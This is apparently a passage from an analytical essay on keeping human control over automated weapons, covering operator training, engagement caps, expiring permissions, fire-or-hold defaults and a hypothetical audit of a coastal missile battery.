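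The results of training so far are discouraging. In 2005 and 2006, a unit preparing to test new Patriot software completed its training events, but its operators and crews did not meet their performance objectives. By 2017 the Army was teaching crews how to question the system's classifications and using incidents like those of 2003 in training. Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He blamed courses that were still too short and personnel practices that moved people on before they became proficient. His account is good evidence that adding a few false tracks to an existing course does not solve the problem, but it does not show how much training would be enough.

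The *Gettysburg* shoot-down suggests that the problem is not confined to the Army. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the shoot-down entirely avoidable. Rushed training, failed equipment and habitual miscommunication had contributed to it.

Training can also make crews too suspicious. If one track in five is false in exercises but only one in a hundred is false in war, operators may learn to veto too readily. Hawley warns that operators who distrust the automation may restrict it too much during a mass attack. Instructors can counter this by including long quiet periods and many real targets, and by scoring mistaken vetoes as well as missed errors.

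### Narrowing a permission that nobody can veto

In some engagements, the crew will have too little time to override the weapon, whatever they learn. Boulanin and colleagues would compensate with stricter limits on the weapon and the place where it is used. Armed forces already control the surroundings of sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automated air defences. They can declare and enforce exclusion zones at sea and in the air. On land, they can use fences and warnings, but these work badly where civilians live.

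The UN experts' draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* included similar limits. It proposed restrictions on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and safeguards against a weapon significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention. It also proposed timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. That wording would allow a weapon that destroys itself after an hour but that nobody can stop sooner.

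Limits on target type and area reduce *q*, as the frigate's two permissions showed. Boulanin and colleagues add that people can program a list of schools, hospitals and other places that the weapon must not strike, but the list will not include a clinic that opened after the last update.

A cap on engagements does nothing to *q*, but it limits the damage when *q* suddenly rises. In the earlier example of a fault that caused nine wrong engagements in three minutes, a cap of four engagements has this effect:

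| | No cap | Cap of four |
|---|---|---|
| Firing stops after | 3 minutes | about 40 seconds |
| Engagements | 18 | 4 |
| Expected wrong engagements | 9 | 2 |
| Most wrong engagements possible | 18 | 4 |

The bound holds even if the crew never notices the fault. But if an officer resets the counter without finding out what the weapon has hit, the fault continues. The cap also applies to each weapon separately, so if ten batteries share the fault, the expected number of wrong engagements is 20. A force could reduce that number by suspending automatic fire everywhere as soon as one battery reports a mistaken hit.

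The cap has a drawback in a large raid. If eight missiles attack, a human must approve four of the engagements. An officer may manage that when the missiles are slow, but not when only 3 seconds are available. A captain who expects raids of eight could set the cap at eight and accept that the same fault would then cause four wrong engagements on average.

An expiry time limits how long a permission can stay in force after its assumptions have become false. Suppose again that a sector clear of friendly aircraft has a one in ten chance each hour of becoming unclear, and that it then stays unclear until somebody checks. A permission that runs for 24 hours without a check will rest on a false assumption for about 15 of them on average. If the permission expires every hour and the crew renews it only after checking the sector, the assumption will be false for an average of about 3 minutes in each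 hour of operation. The crew then has to make 24 checks a day, and the ship loses automatic fire whenever a check is late. A change of watch is also a good time for a permission to expire, because the new crew then has to ask about faults such as the one on *Gettysburg*.

A permission can also lapse automatically when a sensor fails, the weapon leaves its area or the link breaks. Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, returning and self-destructing as possible responses. An interceptor can safely destroy itself over open sea, but a drone that does so over a town may injure people. Any such rule also lets the enemy disarm the weapon by jamming it. A force that cannot accept this has to rely on the other limits throughout the flight. It can at least let the drone travel without a link but require one before it starts to search for targets, the part of the flight that Boulanin and colleagues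 think may need more supervision.

The system-level stop should be assigned to someone who is not handling individual engagements. In the earlier queueing example, an officer who was busy 80 per cent of the time took 40 seconds on average to start on anything new. If the system fires six shots a minute and half are wrong, that delay alone allows two more wrong engagements. An officer who was free could act at once, if allowed to stop the system without asking permission.

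Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work Boulanin and colleagues cite, built such a person into a formula for how many people robots need:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

One drone with one payload needs three people, and twelve such drones need 25. The fan-out formula allowed a single operator for twelve weapons. A crew of 25 would remove much of the staff savings that make drones attractive, and Murphy and Burke also found that too many people make coordination inefficient. Their separate safety officer is useful even for a force that cannot staff the rest of the crew.

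There is less field evidence for these limits than for the accidents that make them seem necessary. Exclusion zones and time limits are established practice, so forces can work with them, but that doesn't show how many mistakes they prevent. The figures for the cap and for hourly expiry are calculated from assumed rates.

### Whether silence should mean fire or hold

Every automated weapon needs a rule for whether to fire when the human does not answer. In the earlier expected-loss model, this rule affects only unchecked targets, and the better choice depends on how many of them are wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. If 1 per cent of unchecked targets are wrong, a force should hold fire only if a wrong engagement is more than 99 times as harmful as a missed threat. If 20 per cent are wrong, the threshold falls to four times.

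Firing by default is therefore defensible when almost nothing but a real threat can meet the conditions for firing, a missed threat is likely to kill people, and there is too little time for a person to approve the shot. The frigate's narrow permission comes close to meeting all three tests. The system should hold fire by default when the target may be a person, when civilians or friendly forces can enter the area, or when waiting would only lose an opportunity to attack. Boulanin and colleagues think weapons aimed at people are likely to need human supervision or direct control in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. They allow that weapons aimed at equipment might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances.

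Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. This division by setting is a reasonable start, but it understates the risk in the air. Patriot, *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* all shot down the wrong aircraft in the kinds of setting he considers simple. Those settings were dangerous because friendly or civilian aircraft were present, so a commander needs to know the traffic as well as the terrain.

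Holding fire by default can let missiles through, a risk that is easy to overlook after an accident. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval. No more ballistic missiles came, so the war did not show how much harm the rule would have done. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

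One system can use both defaults, for example by firing at ballistic missiles unless an officer intervenes and holding fire on everything else unless an officer approves. The console should then show which default applies to each track. An officer who wrongly believes that the weapon will hold fire without approval will take time over a doubtful target while the weapon prepares to fire at it.

### A worked audit

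Officials often describe human control in terms that outsiders cannot check. In June 2026, for example, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer announced a network of AI agents for planning and targeting that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. An auditor with access to a weapon and its crew could test a claim of this kind by asking:

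1. What does the weapon do if the operator does nothing, and does the operator know?
2. When does the operator first see the chosen target, and when does a stop cease to work?
3. What can the operator check that the software has not already taken into account?
4. How often do overrides succeed in realistic drills, and how long do they take?
5. How often does the operator stop a correct engagement?
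6. Are the results any different when nobody touches the console?
7. Who wrote the conditions for firing, when do they lapse, and what ordinary traffic meets them?
8. Who can stop the whole system, and how quickly?

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a manufacturer calls its coastal missile battery "human on the loop". In automatic mode, the battery fires at low, fast objects unless the operator presses a veto button. Over several weeks, auditors feed 200 simulated targets into the console without warning. Of these, 160 are missiles and 40 are friendly or civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly selected. Half of each group appear during quiet watches and half during mass raids.

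| Wrongly selected aircraft | Quiet watches | Mass raids |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the operator | 20 | 20 |
| Operator tried to stop the engagement | 13 | 5 |
| Stopped in time | 11 | 1 |
| Typical window | 24 s | 6 s |
| Typical time for an override to take effect | 14 s | 9 s |

The operators stopped 55 per cent of the wrong engagements on quiet watches and 5 per cent in raids, so the overall rate of 30 per cent (12 out of 40) describes neither situation. With only 20 raid cases, the true rate in raids could be as high as about 25 per cent, and the auditors should run more of them before relying on the 5 per cent figure. The operators also vetoed engagements of 8 of the 160 missiles, which the battery's commander will want to know before asking them to intervene more often.

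The auditors then repeat the raids with nobody at the console. The battery fires at all 20 aircraft, compared with 19 when an operator was present. During a raid, the operator therefore makes almost no difference to individual engagements, even though the button works and the operator is watching. The same comparison would show whether an operator who must approve each engagement is merely a rubber stamp. When operators merely endorse the machine's calculation, Boulanin and colleagues describe the weapons as autonomous ones "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

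The remedies differ between quiet watches and raids. On quiet watches, seven of the nine failures happened because the operator never tried to intervene, so the auditors interview the operators about each one. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2022 framework, suggests three causes to look for: the operator may not have understood the system, may have trusted it too much or may have lacked information about the surroundings. Training could help with the first two, and a fuller display with the third. In raids, the typical override takes 9 seconds but the typical window is 6 seconds, so the auditors examine the permission given in advance.

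Auditors run a week of recorded peacetime air traffic through the battery's settings with the launchers disconnected. Of 6,000 tracks, 12 meet the conditions for firing, all of them friendly jets returning to a nearby airfield. The auditors then repeat the test without the flights that a different approach route would have kept out of the sector, and only one track qualifies. The new route removes more wrong targets than the operator did, though the air force uses some extra fuel to fly it.

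Finally, the auditors simulate a fault that makes the battery fire six times a minute. The duty commander takes 50 seconds to notice and stop it, and by then it has fired five shots. A cap of four shots would have stopped it sooner. The manufacturer can fairly claim that on quiet watches a person holds a usable, if unreliable, veto. During a raid, whoever approved the settings made the decision to fire, and the ministry has to defend those settings as a standing authorisation.
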